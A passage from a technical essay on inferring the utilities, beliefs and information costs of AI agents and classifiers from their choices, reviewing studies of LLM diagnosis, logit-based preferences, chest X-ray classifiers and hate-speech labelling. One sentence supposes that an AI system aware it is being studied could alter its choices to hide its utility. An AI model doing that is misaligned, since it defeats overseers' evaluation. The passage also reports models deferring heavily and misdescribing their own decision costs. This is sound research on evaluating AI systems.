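The construction relies on assigning a right fix one value in the first batch and an unrelated value in the second. Suppose the analyst doesn't know the stakes S in the first batch but knows that the stakes in the second are four times as large. The unknown S then multiplies both sides of the NIAC comparison, so the agent that was right 80% of the time in the first batch and 70% in the second still fails for every positive S, and only indifference fits its data.

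The analyst has to know how the stakes change, though, and quadrupling the points in a prompt may not quadruple the agent's stakes. If utility is proportional to points, the agent that was right 70% and then 90% of the time responded too weakly to the reward to fit the Shannon cost. Without that assumption, the same accuracies fit the cost exactly, with the second batch worth about 2.6 times as much to the agent as the first. A weak response to rewards can therefore come from the information cost or from how much the agent values the points. Dean and Neligh avoided this problem by rewarding people with chances to win a prize, but there is no comparable guarantee for a language model reading about points in a prompt.

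Changing the available actions also helps, provided each outcome keeps its utility. *Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) works through an example with a good, a middling and a bad prize. For the coding agent, these could be a right fix, handing the task to a person, and a wrong fix. We can set the utility of a right fix to 1 and that of a wrong fix to 0. Handing over has an unknown utility m wherever the bug is, and the bug's two possible locations are equally likely.

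| Available actions | Action taken | Share of tasks | Probability of a parser bug when taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixes | Parser fix | 50% | 0.8 |
| | Cache fix | 50% | 0.2 |
| Two fixes or handing over | Parser fix | 25% | 1.0 |
| | Cache fix | 25% | 0.2 |
| | Hand over | 50% | 0.4 |

When the agent handed over, the cache fix would have been right 60% of the time, so m is at least 0.6. When it committed the cache fix, the fix was right 80% of the time, so m is at most 0.8. NIAC does not tighten these bounds in this example.

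Stronger assumptions about how the agent learns narrow the possible values of m. If the agent has a fixed capacity, it could have reused its signal from the first problem in the second and earned 0.8. It earned 0.45 + 0.5m, so m must be at least 0.7. If it receives the same signal whatever its options, m must be exactly 0.8. The agent commits the cache fix at the same belief in both problems, but half as often when it can hand over. With an unchanged signal, it must sometimes hand over at that belief, so it must be indifferent between handing over and committing the fix. The agent's choices are the same in all three cases, so the extra precision comes entirely from the assumptions about how it learns.

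The analyst may instead know the relative payoffs within each problem but not how much the problem matters to the agent. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that allowing a separate positive multiplier on the utility in each problem weakens NIAC to a condition like GARP. The 80% and 70% accuracies then pass, as long as a point in the first batch is worth at least four times as much as a point in the second. But the agent that learned one of three facts about each bug still fails. Reassigning the facts around the cycle would have raised the payoff in every batch, so no positive multipliers can remove the violation.

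A known cost also becomes useful when the analyst can compare choices from several sets of actions under one utility. Lipnowski and Ravid give an example with three equally likely states and three actions, which we can read as fixes, with a different one harmful in each state. The agent takes the harmful fix a fifth of the time and each of the others two fifths of the time. When only two fixes are available and one of them is harmful, it takes the harmful one a third of the time. The odds between a harmful and a harmless fix are 1 to 2 in both cases, as the Shannon cost requires here. The square of the Shannon cost doesn't fit, because the agent learns different amounts in the two cases, so the marginal cost of information would differ and the odds should change. The analyst can make this comparison without knowing the payoffs.

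### Scale, ratios and choosing within the bounds

Even these restrictions leave the scale of the utility open, because choices fix at most the ratio of the stakes to the information cost. With stakes of S and 4S, the bounds on the extra cost of the 90% signal become 0.2S and 0.8S, but S remains unknown. Likewise, an accuracy of 90% under the Shannon cost implies stakes of about 2.2κ, where κ is the cost per unit of information, so a more accurate model may have more at stake or a lower κ. A posted price for inspection can supply a unit for the utility if the agent gives up something it values when it pays.

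Choices also cannot reveal how much the agent likes each state. For example, adding 10 to the utility of every action when the bug is in the parser would not change what the agent does. Lipnowski and Ravid can recover the agent's utility, up to a constant added to every action's utility in a given state, when the Shannon cost or another smooth cost is fully known and the agent takes each action at least some of the time in every state.

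When the data give only a range of possible utilities, reporting a single one means choosing it by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) lists several conventions for utilities inferred from choices under a budget, such as taking the centre of the range or the utility that satisfies the inequalities that the choices imply with the largest margin. It also considers a radar that has reason to hide its utility from an adversary trying to infer it. The radar can give up a little performance so that its responses only just satisfy the inequalities, which makes its true utility harder to estimate. An AI system that could tell it was being studied might also change its choices to obscure its utility.

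### What the choices show about learning

The same methods can bound what the agent learned. In *Rationalizable Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) study what an analyst can infer about this learning from choices alone, assuming it is consistent with optimal behaviour. The revealed signal gives a lower limit on what the agent learned. The working-paper version refines Blackwell's comparison of signals by requiring that each action remain optimal at every belief that led to it.

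Suppose the agent's parser fixes are right 70% of the time, and a right fix is worth the same wherever the bug is. An equal mix of 0.6 and 0.8 beliefs that the bug is in the parser fits this record. An equal mix of 0.4 and 1 does not, because at 0.4 the agent would have committed the cache fix. If the agent could also have handed the task over for a utility of 0.7, its belief must have been exactly 0.7 every time. But if the utility might be constant, the choices set no upper limit on how much the agent knew, because an agent that is right 70% of the time might have known the answer in every task and been indifferent to whether its fix was right.

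Comparing problems can also reveal differences in an agent's beliefs that neither problem shows alone. In the handover example, the parser fix had a 0.8 chance of being right when only the two fixes were available. If the agent's signal was the same in both problems, it made half of the parser fixes when it was certain that the bug was in the parser. It made the other half when its belief that the bug was there averaged 0.6, and in those cases it handed over once it could.

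### Mistaking beliefs for utilities

Everything so far assumes that the agent's beliefs match the true frequencies. When they don't, an analyst can easily mistake a false belief for an unusual utility. The agent's choice between two fixes depends on its odds that the bug is in the parser rather than the cache, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes. Doubling those odds and halving the stakes of a parser bug would leave every choice the same. Suppose the agent commits the parser fix in cases where the bug is in the parser only a third of the time. It may think that missing a parser bug is at least twice as bad as missing a cache bug, or it may consider the two mistakes equally bad and wrongly believe that the locations are equally likely.

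An analyst can try to separate a model's beliefs from its utilities by asking it for its probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* for four diagnoses: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from patient datasets, and the other two from probability models specified by clinicians. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. In one prompt, they asked the model for the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, they asked whether it could make a decision, and which decision it would make if it had to. They counted the model as deferring if it answered that it could not decide.

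They then estimated three costs: a false positive (FP), a false negative (FN) and deferring. If p is the reported probability of illness, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of (1 − p) × FP, ruling it out has an expected loss of p × FN, and deferring has a fixed loss. The model's choices won't follow these losses perfectly, so the researchers used a logit model, in which

probability of an action ∝ exp(−expected loss / noise).

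Multiplying all the losses and the noise by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the researchers set the noise to 1 and interpreted only the ratios FN/FP and deferral/FP. If FN/FP is 4, for example, a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, and a model that can't defer should diagnose illness whenever p is above 0.2.

The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one given the probability and the costs used in that column. The first column uses the costs the model reported when asked about the task in general. The others use costs estimated from its decisions under each prompt.

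| Model | Self-reported costs | Standard prompt | Own probability in prompt | True probability in prompt | Target costs in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

The models described their own behaviour poorly. Most reported a much higher FN/FP ratio than their decisions implied, and asking about a specific patient did little to help. The comparison somewhat favours the estimated costs over the reported ones, because the estimates were fitted to the same decisions they are scored on. High scores under the standard prompt can also be misleading. In some settings the models nearly always deferred, and a model that always defers scores 100% once the estimated cost of deferring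 is low enough. The prompt's wording may have encouraged deferral, since a model asked whether it can decide could think the question is about its confidence.

GPT-5 with high reasoning went from 74.6% to 100% when the prompt included the probability it had reported in a separate conversation. The models also became more decisive, which raised the estimated disutility of deferring. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stating a probability changes the model's effective preferences. Another explanation is that the model wasn't using its reported probability in its original decisions. Both explanations predict the same change in behaviour, so we can't tell which is right from choices and reported probabilities alone.

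The researchers also told the models which costs to use. The estimated ratios usually moved towards the target, but some fell short, overshot or moved the wrong way. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek-R1. Llama was the most likely to overshoot.

For each prompt, they predicted how much the model's losses would fall if only its costs or only its beliefs changed. With prompts that stated costs, the predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model actually adopted instead of the target costs, which is good evidence that such prompts act mainly on something resembling a utility. With prompts that stated the true probability, the correlation was −0.26 and rose to 0.75 only when the estimated costs could change too, so correcting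 the model's beliefs also changed other parts of its decision rule.

Several checks suggest that random errors in the reported probabilities matter little. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the estimated ratios under the standard prompt by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports per case changed these ratios by less than 2%. A systematic error could still bias the estimates. If a model acts on odds of illness that are always twice the odds it reports, FN/FP will look about twice as large as it is, and averaging more reports won't reveal the error.

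There is some evidence that stating the cost of a wrong diagnosis systematically affects the probabilities a model reports. A Bayesian agent's probability of illness should not depend on that cost. When the researchers put costs in the prompt that asked for probabilities, Llama's reports moved by 0.22 (root mean square), compared with 0.10 when they repeated the standard question. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 0.11 and 0.09.

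None of the models could gather more information before diagnosing, so the experiment measures the disutility of errors without needing to separate it from the disutility of gathering information. An analyst could use the estimated disutility of errors as the known utility in a later test of inspection, if it stayed the same in both tasks. The shift that came from merely adding a probability to the prompt makes that assumption risky.

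### Whether logits solve the problem

An analyst can sometimes see the scores that lead to a language model's choice. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this conversion has exactly the form of the logit model of choice. If the model must answer A or B with one token, an analyst can treat the gap between the two logits as a utility gap multiplied by an unknown scale. Buchanan and Foster measured the logit gap directly in models with downloadable weights and estimated it from repeated answers in proprietary models.

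In one study, twelve models chose between pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ. The study assumed a utility of μ − β(σ² + μ²), where a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, and β varied nearly fourfold, from about 0.003 to 0.011. β is a ratio of two slopes, so the unknown scale cancels.

The scale varied much more. A one-unit rise in utility widened the logit gap by 1.48 for Gemma 4 and by 0.04 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model. A larger scale makes a model's choices less random, so the difference doesn't show that Gemma puts almost forty times as much weight on returns. From sampled answers alone, an analyst also can't separate the scale from the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

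Logits can show instability that the final choice hides. When the two portfolios were identical, Gemma put almost all the probability on one label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both changed the relative odds of the original two in every model, to varying degrees. Yet every model consistently favoured portfolios with higher returns and lower risk, and most ranked portfolios without contradiction nearly all the time. Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position by averaging over both orders. This gives a cleaner estimate of risk aversion, but a user sees the portfolios in only one order, so the average may not match the choice that user gets.

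To validate the method, they trained two versions of the smaller Llama model, one to have a β of 0.0001 and the other a β of 0.0045. Their estimates on new portfolios were 0.000087 and 0.00456, so the estimator works when the model has the assumed kind of utility. But any set of logits can be written as utilities plus random noise, so the match between the two formulas is not evidence that a model has a stable utility. Testing for one requires comparing the model's answers across prompts.

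Logits also don't separate beliefs from utilities. In the portfolio task, the prompt states the returns and risks, so the experimenters can assume the model believes them, but a coding agent has to judge where the bug is. If the stakes are S and the agent assigns probability p to the bug being in the parser, the logit gap between the two fixes is proportional to S × (2p − 1). Stakes of 4 and a probability of 0.75 give the same gap as stakes of 10 and a probability of 0.6.

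The method also rules out inspection by design, since each model answers with a single token and cannot reason first. Buchanan and Foster describe the result as the preference a model has before it reasons, and they leave open whether that preference survives longer deliberation. When an agent does reason or run a test before it answers, the final logits depend on what it learned, but alone they don't show how much it was willing to give up to learn it.

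## Tests on trained classifiers and language models

Researchers have run these tests on a neural network that reads chest X-rays and on language models that label text. Once deployed, none of these systems could choose to look further before answering. The experiments therefore test whether the systems' right and wrong answers fit the theory of costly learning. What a pass means depends on what the researchers varied and what they assumed about the utility.

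In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) chose the utility and changed it between conditions. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) inferred the utility from the same answers they were testing. In *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, Zhao and Abdi (2026) assumed a utility and varied how garbled the text was.

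| Study | What varied | Utility | Conditions tested | Could the data have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplin and colleagues | Weight on missed pneumonia during training | Known, because it is the training loss | NIAS, NIAC and NIS | Yes, and they failed NIS |
| Jain and Krishnamurthy | Star rating of the reviews, in one of two examples | Unknown, and free to differ in every environment | NIAS and NIAC | Only by coincidence |
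| Zhao and Abdi | Share of words garbled | Assumed to be 1 for any right label | NIAS | Yes, but a keyword filter could pass |

### Retraining a chest X-ray classifier

CheXNeXt is a neural network for detecting diseases in chest X-rays. Caplin and colleagues retrained it to give each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. They used 112,120 X-rays with automatically generated labels, 1.27% of which indicated pneumonia. For a score of a, the training loss is

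−β ln a if the X-ray shows pneumonia, and −(1 − β) ln(1 − a) if it does not.

A higher β makes missed pneumonia worse relative to a false alarm. The researchers set β to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99; 0.99 is close to the weighting in earlier work on the network. Because training is partly random, they repeated the training about 400 times for each weighting (an appendix says 480) and averaged the scores of 96 networks for each X-ray.

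The utility here is the negative of the loss, so the analyst knows it exactly and can change it at will, which no experimenter can do with a person. The X-rays and the prior are the same in every condition, so NIAC applies.

To satisfy NIAS, the network should not simply report the probability of pneumonia. If that probability is γ, given what the network has learned, the score with the lowest expected loss is

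a = βγ / [βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ)].

With β at 0.99, the network should give a score of 0.99 to an X-ray that has a 50% chance of showing pneumonia. If it has learned nothing about an X-ray, it should give a score of 0.56, even though only 1.27% of X-rays show pneumonia. Someone who read these scores as the network's beliefs would conclude that it greatly overestimates the chance of pneumonia.

Caplin and colleagues sorted the scores for each weighting into ten groups and plotted each group's pneumonia rate against its average score. The points lie close to the curve that the formula predicts. The evidence for NIAS is this visual match, with no formal test. Averaging many networks probably helped, since single deep networks are often overconfident, which would violate NIAS.

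The researchers then used the formula to convert the scores back into probabilities and worked out the best scores for each of the three losses. The table shows the average loss, multiplied by 100, that each set of networks would incur.

| Loss used for scoring | Trained with β = 0.7 | Trained with β = 0.9 | Trained with β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
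| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

If the training process had a fixed capacity, training on a given loss would do at least as well on that loss as training on any other. But the networks trained with β at 0.7 did best on all three losses. Caplin and colleagues reject NIS with a p-value of 0.001, after a conservative correction for multiple comparisons. The differences are small, though. Under the heaviest weighting, a network that reported only the base rate would have a loss of about 1.54 in the table's units. Training on that loss reduced it to 1.370, and training with β at 0.7 reduced it to 1.365, so the reduction from using the matching loss was about 3% smaller.

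NIAC allows the training process to miss a better signal, as long as no reassignment of the signals among the losses would lower the total loss. The data come closest to failing this test when the 0.7 and 0.9 networks are swapped. Using the 0.9 networks for the 0.7 loss would raise that loss by 2.548 hundred-thousandths, and using the 0.7 networks for the 0.9 loss would lower that loss by 2.529 hundred-thousandths. The swap would therefore raise the total by 0.019 hundred-thousandths, which is too small to show in the table, and the data pass. Any reassignment that involves the 0.99 networks would add at least 5.4 hundred-thousandths.

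This pass is much weaker evidence than the rejection of NIS. When Caplin and colleagues resampled the X-rays, only 53% of the resampled datasets satisfied NIAC. The comparison between 0.7 and 0.9 is so close to a tie that it would pass about half the time by chance, so the comparisons with 0.99 presumably held in most samples. The researchers argue that the test was powerful because any other assignment of signals to losses would have failed, but swapping 0.7 and 0.9 would have failed by only 0.019. The data are compatible with costly learning but support it only modestly.

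If costly learning is the right description, some pseudo-cost kept the training process from using the better signal every time. The reasoning that bounded the extra cost of the coding agent's 90% signal also applies here. It puts the cost of the signal from training at 0.9 between 4.5 and 9.9 hundred-thousandths above that of the signal from training at 0.99, and the cost of the signal from training at 0.7 a further 2.529 to 2.548 higher. The narrowness of the second range, which would normally indicate a precise estimate, here indicates that the data come close to violating NIAC.

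An earlier version of *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) suggests that training behaves as if information were costly because the code uses the loss to determine how much the model learns. In this experiment, the training program cut the size of its updates tenfold whenever the loss on a separate set of X-rays stopped improving, and it used the same loss to determine when to stop. Changing β can change when these rules take effect. Computer scientists have a related idea, implicit regularisation, in which training selects a network as if the loss contained an extra penalty for complexity.

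The learner in this experiment is the training process. Once training ends, the network performs the same computation on every X-ray, however much depends on the answer. The incentives affected which networks training produced, so the results don't show whether any of those networks would seek more information when more was at stake. The researchers also wrote the utility themselves.

### When a heavier weight weakens learning

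The heaviest weighting penalized missed pneumonia most, yet it produced the least useful signal under all three losses. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) studied this effect with new networks and more tasks. In each task, they weighted errors on one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times as heavily as errors on any other. They trained some networks on this weighted loss. They trained others on the unweighted loss, then adjusted those networks' outputs with a formula like the one above. The table gives the weighted loss for both methods, averaged over five runs, though only the first method was trained to minimize that loss.

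| Class with extra weight | Weights used in training | Weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Collapsed lung (X-ray) | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cat (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple tree (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 |

In every task except infiltration, the worst run that applied the weights after training beat the best run that trained with them. The effect on final classifications was smaller. The researchers' measure of classification utility rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change on average for enlarged heart or infiltration.

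Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating the loss's reward for choosing a good output, given what the network has learned, from its reward for learning more. Suppose there are two classes, weighted 99 to 1. At a belief of 0.5 in the heavily weighted class, the best score to output is 0.99. If further learning raised the belief to 0.9, the best score would be about 0.999. The output hardly changes, so the loss gives little reward for telling the two cases apart. If only one class counts, the network can always name that class and gains nothing from learning. At very low probabilities, however, a heavy weight can make learning more valuable.

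The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. In the CheXNeXt experiment, raising β from 0.7 to 0.99 also cut the average weight per X-ray from about 0.31 to 0.02. That drop alone would have given a learner with a fixed cost of information less reason to learn. Autor and colleagues removed this difference by scaling the weights so that a network that reported only the base rates would start with the same loss under both methods. Using a theoretical model with two classes, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that weighting is certain to reduce the value of extra information at every belief only if neither weight exceeds 1, the weight in the ordinary loss. Larger weights can make training more informative. The rescaled weights in *Misaligned by Design* must exceed 1 for the favoured class, so Gans's condition does not guarantee the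 losses in the table, which are an experimental finding.

There may also be a purely statistical explanation. When a small share of the images carries most of the weight, the network effectively learns from fewer examples, so what it learns is noisier. Autor and colleagues consider a version of this explanation and object that, if it were right, unweighted training should do better even without the later adjustment, which it does not. This objection may not settle the matter, because unadjusted scores don't measure what the weighted loss optimizes. Noisier learning and weaker incentives to learn could both produce the pattern in the table.

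On either explanation, the result shows that inferring stakes from learning can be misleading. In the first section's example, an agent that paid more for a test revealed that it had more at stake. The same reasoning would suggest that the networks with the better signal were trained with more weight on pneumonia, but they were trained with less.

### Inferring utilities for language-model agents

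Jain and Krishnamurthy start from an agent's answers and look for a utility that explains them. Their main example is an agent that rates text on a six-level scale from 0 (non-hateful) to 5 (most toxic). A Llama model answers six yes-or-no questions about a comment, such as whether it is insulting or promotes violence, and a program keeps the most severe feature the model reports. Another program updates the probabilities of the six levels by Bayes' rule and picks the level with the lowest expected cost, using a cost function the researchers wrote. Because part of the agent maximises expected utility by design, finding a utility that explains its answers would be weak evidence about Llama itself. Jain and Krishnamurthy say that the method also works for a language model without the added programs.

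The data are 200 pairs of a true level and a chosen level. There are 36 possible combinations, so each has fewer than six observations on average. The theorem requires at least two environments, which correspond to the decision problems in NIAC, but Jain and Krishnamurthy present the 200 pairs as one dataset and do not list separate environments.

They do specify the environments in a second example, where GPT-4o mini reads Amazon reviews. The state is whether the product is good or bad, judged by its average rating, and each star rating from 1 to 5 is an environment. The action is the model's combination of answers to three questions: whether the reviewer would recommend the product, whether the reviewer praises its durability, and whether it met the reviewer's expectations. The inferred utilities for good and bad products are almost the same in the one-star environment, and the gap widens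 as the rating rises.

The text differs between one-star and five-star reviews but the model's stakes do not, so this should not be read as a change in what the model values. A one-star review of a good product may contain as many complaints as a one-star review of a bad one, and a model that reported both accurately would give the same answers for each. The utility depends on the product, but the model was asked only about the review. NIAC would also require good products to be equally common at every rating, which would not happen naturally because bad products attract more one-star reviews.

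Many utilities fit each dataset, so Jain and Krishnamurthy select the one that satisfies the NIAS and NIAC inequalities with the largest margin. This rule needs a limit on the size of the utilities, because multiplying every utility and cost by ten would also multiply the margins by ten.

The coding agent shows how much the rule adds to the data. In an earlier example, its parser fixes were right with probability 0.875 and its cache fixes with probability 0.75. Call the stakes P when the bug is in the parser and C when it is in the cache, and let neither exceed 1. NIAS holds whenever P is between one seventh of C and three times C. The two margins are

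0.875P − 0.125C for parser fixes, and 0.75C − 0.25P for cache fixes.

The smaller margin is largest when C is 1 and P is about 0.78. The rule would therefore imply that the agent cares 22% less about parser bugs, although equal stakes fully explain its choices. Jain and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the selected utility may not be close to the true one. They offer a second rule, which favours utilities with many zeros and requires the analyst to set the margins by trial and error.

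In the hate-speech result, the selected utilities are higher for correct or nearly correct labels, as one would expect from an agent that is usually right. Among the correct labels, the utility is highest for level 5, the most toxic state, and Jain and Krishnamurthy conclude that the agent values classifying that state correctly the most. Choices can't support that comparison across states, because they don't reveal how much an agent likes each state. The cost function that Jain and Krishnamurthy describe for this agent gives every correct label the same cost, zero.

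Passing the test is not evidence of rational inattention either. Each environment has its own utilities, so the construction in the previous section can rationalise almost any data. Requiring a positive margin excludes mostly coincidences, such as two actions with identical revealed posteriors. The result summarises how often the agent gives each label in each state, and a table of those frequencies would contain the same information.

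Jain and Krishnamurthy also motivate their model by comparing rational inattention with self-attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some parts of its input more weight than others. But a standard model does the same amount of computation however it distributes those weights, so self-attention doesn't supply the trade-off between accuracy and effort that the economic theory requires.

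### Garbled text and the cost of information

Zhao and Abdi tested GPT-5.2, GPT-3.5, Gemini-2.5 and Gemini-2.0 on detecting hate speech. They took 400 online comments, half of them hateful, and produced eleven versions of each. The first version was unaltered. In the other ten, the chance that each word had letters swapped, replaced, deleted or added rose from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The models labelled every version as hateful or not.

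With clean text, GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the hateful comments and 12% of the others. With every word garbled, it flagged 21% and 2%. Zhao and Abdi model the garbling as making a hateful comment look harmless with probability q. They treat GPT-5.2 as responding rationally to how the comment looks, with a reward r for a right answer and a Shannon cost of λ per unit of information.

They test only NIAS, leaving out NIAC on the grounds that garbling changes how often comments look harmless, and hence the prior. NIAC could not have helped anyway, because the reward was the same at every noise level. Even with a common prior, exchanging signals between levels would leave the total reward unchanged. They would have needed to change the reward while keeping the text the same to test whether the models obtain more information when it is worth more.

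Because nobody can observe q, Zhao and Abdi test NIAS at the value that makes it hardest to satisfy. Their inequality looks complicated, but it simplifies. If f is the share of harmless comments that the model flags, and d is the share of hateful ones, it becomes

d ≥ 3f.

Since half the comments are hateful, this means at least three quarters of the flagged comments must be hateful. For GPT-5.2, the figure was between 83% and 91% at every noise level, a statistically significant difference from the threshold each time. The other three models showed no significant violation.

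A fixed classifier could easily pass this test. Suppose a filter flags any comment containing an intact word from a list, and catches 80% of hateful comments and 5% of harmless ones when the text is clean. If garbling destroys the same share of matches in both groups, the filter will still flag hateful comments at 16 times the rate of harmless ones, so it passes at every noise level. Like GPT-5.2, it would also clear more of the harmless comments when every word was garbled. Yet the filter has no stakes and doesn't decide how closely to read. A classifier can fail the test, but failure would show that it flags too many harmless comments.

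Zhao and Abdi then estimate λ for each model. The choices determine only the ratio of r to λ, so the researchers set r to 1 for all four models because the prompts were identical. This gives a λ of 0.559 for GPT-3.5, 0.625 for GPT-5.2, 0.68 for Gemini-2.5 and 0.85 for Gemini-2.0. They interpret a higher λ as a higher cost of processing the text, which leads the model to attend less to it.

With clean text and equal priors, the Shannon model makes the log-odds of a right answer equal to r/λ. When r is 1, λ therefore depends only on accuracy, with 0.559 corresponding to 86% and 0.625 to 83%. GPT-3.5, the older model, has the lower λ because the fitted curve gives it the higher accuracy. It may be more accurate because the text was easier for it to process, its training included more similar examples or its answers matched those of the people who labelled the comments more often. The same prompt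 also doesn't guarantee the same reward, because the models may differ in how much weight they give to following it.

The ranking also depends on the sample. With 1,000 comments and the same mix of garbling, λ was 0.345 for GPT-5.2 and 0.461 for GPT-3.5, which reverses their order. GPT-5.2 also had the lower λ under two other mixes. Within the larger sample, each model's λ changed little from one mix to another, as Zhao and Abdi emphasise, but the estimate for GPT-5.2 fell by almost half between the two samples.

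These accuracies are hard to interpret because the researchers put several comments in each request. They found that a model that detected one hateful comment became more likely to classify the others as hateful. To reduce this effect, they grouped comments with the same true label. But within a hateful group, this spillover produces correct answers, and at high noise levels one legible comment could reveal the label of the whole group. The measured accuracy may therefore be higher than a platform would get by checking comments one at a time.

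### The case for as-if models

None of these researchers claims to have found a utility stored inside a network. Caplin and colleagues defend their method as *as-if* modelling, a standard approach in economics. Engineers understand the components of a modern network, but nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from them, and the custom parts in commercial systems make this harder. Economists face the same difficulty with people. Their models of attention leave out eye movements and neural firing, and they test whether choices match those of someone who learns and acts optimally. A theorem like the one behind NIAC identifies exactly which data would match. Caplin and colleagues also count the rejection of a fixed capacity as progress, because it rules out the natural assumption that training simply optimises the given loss as well as possible.

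This defence seems right for predicting what training will do. The 2022 version of their paper suggested that someone who minds a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as much as a false alarm might still get better results by weighting the two errors equally in training. *Misaligned by Design* then found the same advantage for other diseases, for photographs and for a different kind of network. An engineer can use that finding without knowing whether anything in the network resembles a cost or a belief.

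This does not show that the network itself has a utility. Autor and colleagues model the problem in two steps, forming probabilities and then choosing an output, but they say a network need not work that way. They also decline to call their classifiers *mesa-optimisers*, a term for trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective.

As-if models that fit the same data can also predict different results in the next experiment. The keyword filter and a rationally inattentive reader can both pass Zhao and Abdi's test at every noise level. But if the reward for a correct label rose, the reader would examine the comments more closely, while the filter would flag the same ones as before.

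## Searches, tool calls and the decision to stop

Unlike a trained classifier, a coding agent can look further before it answers, by running a test, searching the documentation or asking the user. Each step leaves a record, and an experimenter can charge the agent for taking it. The switching price, at which the agent stops buying an inspection, depends both on how much the agent cares about being right and on how likely it thinks it is to be wrong.

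### What a switching price measures

Suppose the agent's preferred fix has a probability e of being wrong, with e at most one half, and the stakes are S. A perfect test removes the chance of error, so by the value-of-information formula it is worth eS. If the agent counts the price as a loss of utility, then

switching price = chance of error × stakes.

A switching price of 3 fits both an agent with stakes of 10 and a 30% chance of error and one with stakes of 50 and a 6% chance of error. Both agents buy at every price below 3 and at none above it, so trying more prices on the same task will not distinguish them.

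An analyst can change the odds of error by a known factor. Suppose the analyst shows the agent a log entry that is twice as likely to appear when the agent's preferred fix is wrong as when it is right. By Bayes' rule, this clue doubles the odds that the fix is wrong, whatever they were before. A second, independent clue of the same strength doubles them again.

| Evidence against the preferred fix | Switching price with stakes of 10 and a 30% chance of error | Switching price with stakes of 50 and a 6% chance of error |
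|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| One clue | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Two clues | 3.7 | 10.2 |

If one clue multiplies the switching price by r, the original chance of error was 2/r − 1. Dividing the original price by that chance gives the stakes. The analyst can then predict the third price from the first two and use the second clue to check the prediction. After the second clue, the price falls to 3.7 for the agent with low stakes because that agent now prefers the other fix, which has only a 37% chance of being wrong. If the observed price differs from the prediction, the agent may not be updating by Bayes' rule, its stakes may have changed, or it may not be weighing the price against the value of the test.

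The test may also have a drawback that the analyst didn't include in its price, such as delay, which lowers every switching price by the same amount. An analyst who knows the chance of error in each condition can easily detect this. For example, switching prices of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 at error rates of 30%, 20% and 10% lie on a straight line. The slope gives stakes of 10, and the line reaches −0.5 at an error rate of zero, so the drawback is equivalent to adding 0.5 to the test's price.

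### When inspecting discounts the reward

As with the retrieval rule described earlier, the stakes don't affect the decision to inspect if each inspection multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize worth S. The agent can commit to the likelier box, which holds the prize with probability p, or open a box first and then take the prize for certain. Committing yields pS and inspecting yields γS, so the agent should inspect exactly when p is below γ. An analyst who lowers γ until the agent stops inspecting learns the agent's belief p but nothing about its utility.

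The discount factor at which an agent stops inspecting can still be useful alongside a switching price. If an agent stops at 0.7 and will pay up to 3 for the test, its chance of error is 30% and its stakes are 3 / 0.3 = 10. If it stops at 0.94 and will pay the same price, its chance of error is 6% and its stakes are 3 / 0.06 = 50.

The cancellation holds only if a wrong choice is worth exactly zero. Suppose instead that the agent loses S when it chooses wrongly, and that inspecting discounts only the prize. Committing then has an expected value of (2p − 1)S, so an agent with confidence p = 0.7 keeps inspecting until the discount factor falls to 0.4. An analyst who assumed that a wrong choice was worth zero would infer a confidence of 0.4, which is impossible because confidence in the likelier of two boxes must be at least 0.5.

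Ding and colleagues state the two-box rule for any number of boxes: commit if the likeliest box has a probability above γ, and otherwise inspect it. Their appendix contains a recursive calculation that contradicts this. If the likeliest box has probability q, inspecting it first yields

γ × [q + (1 − q) × V],

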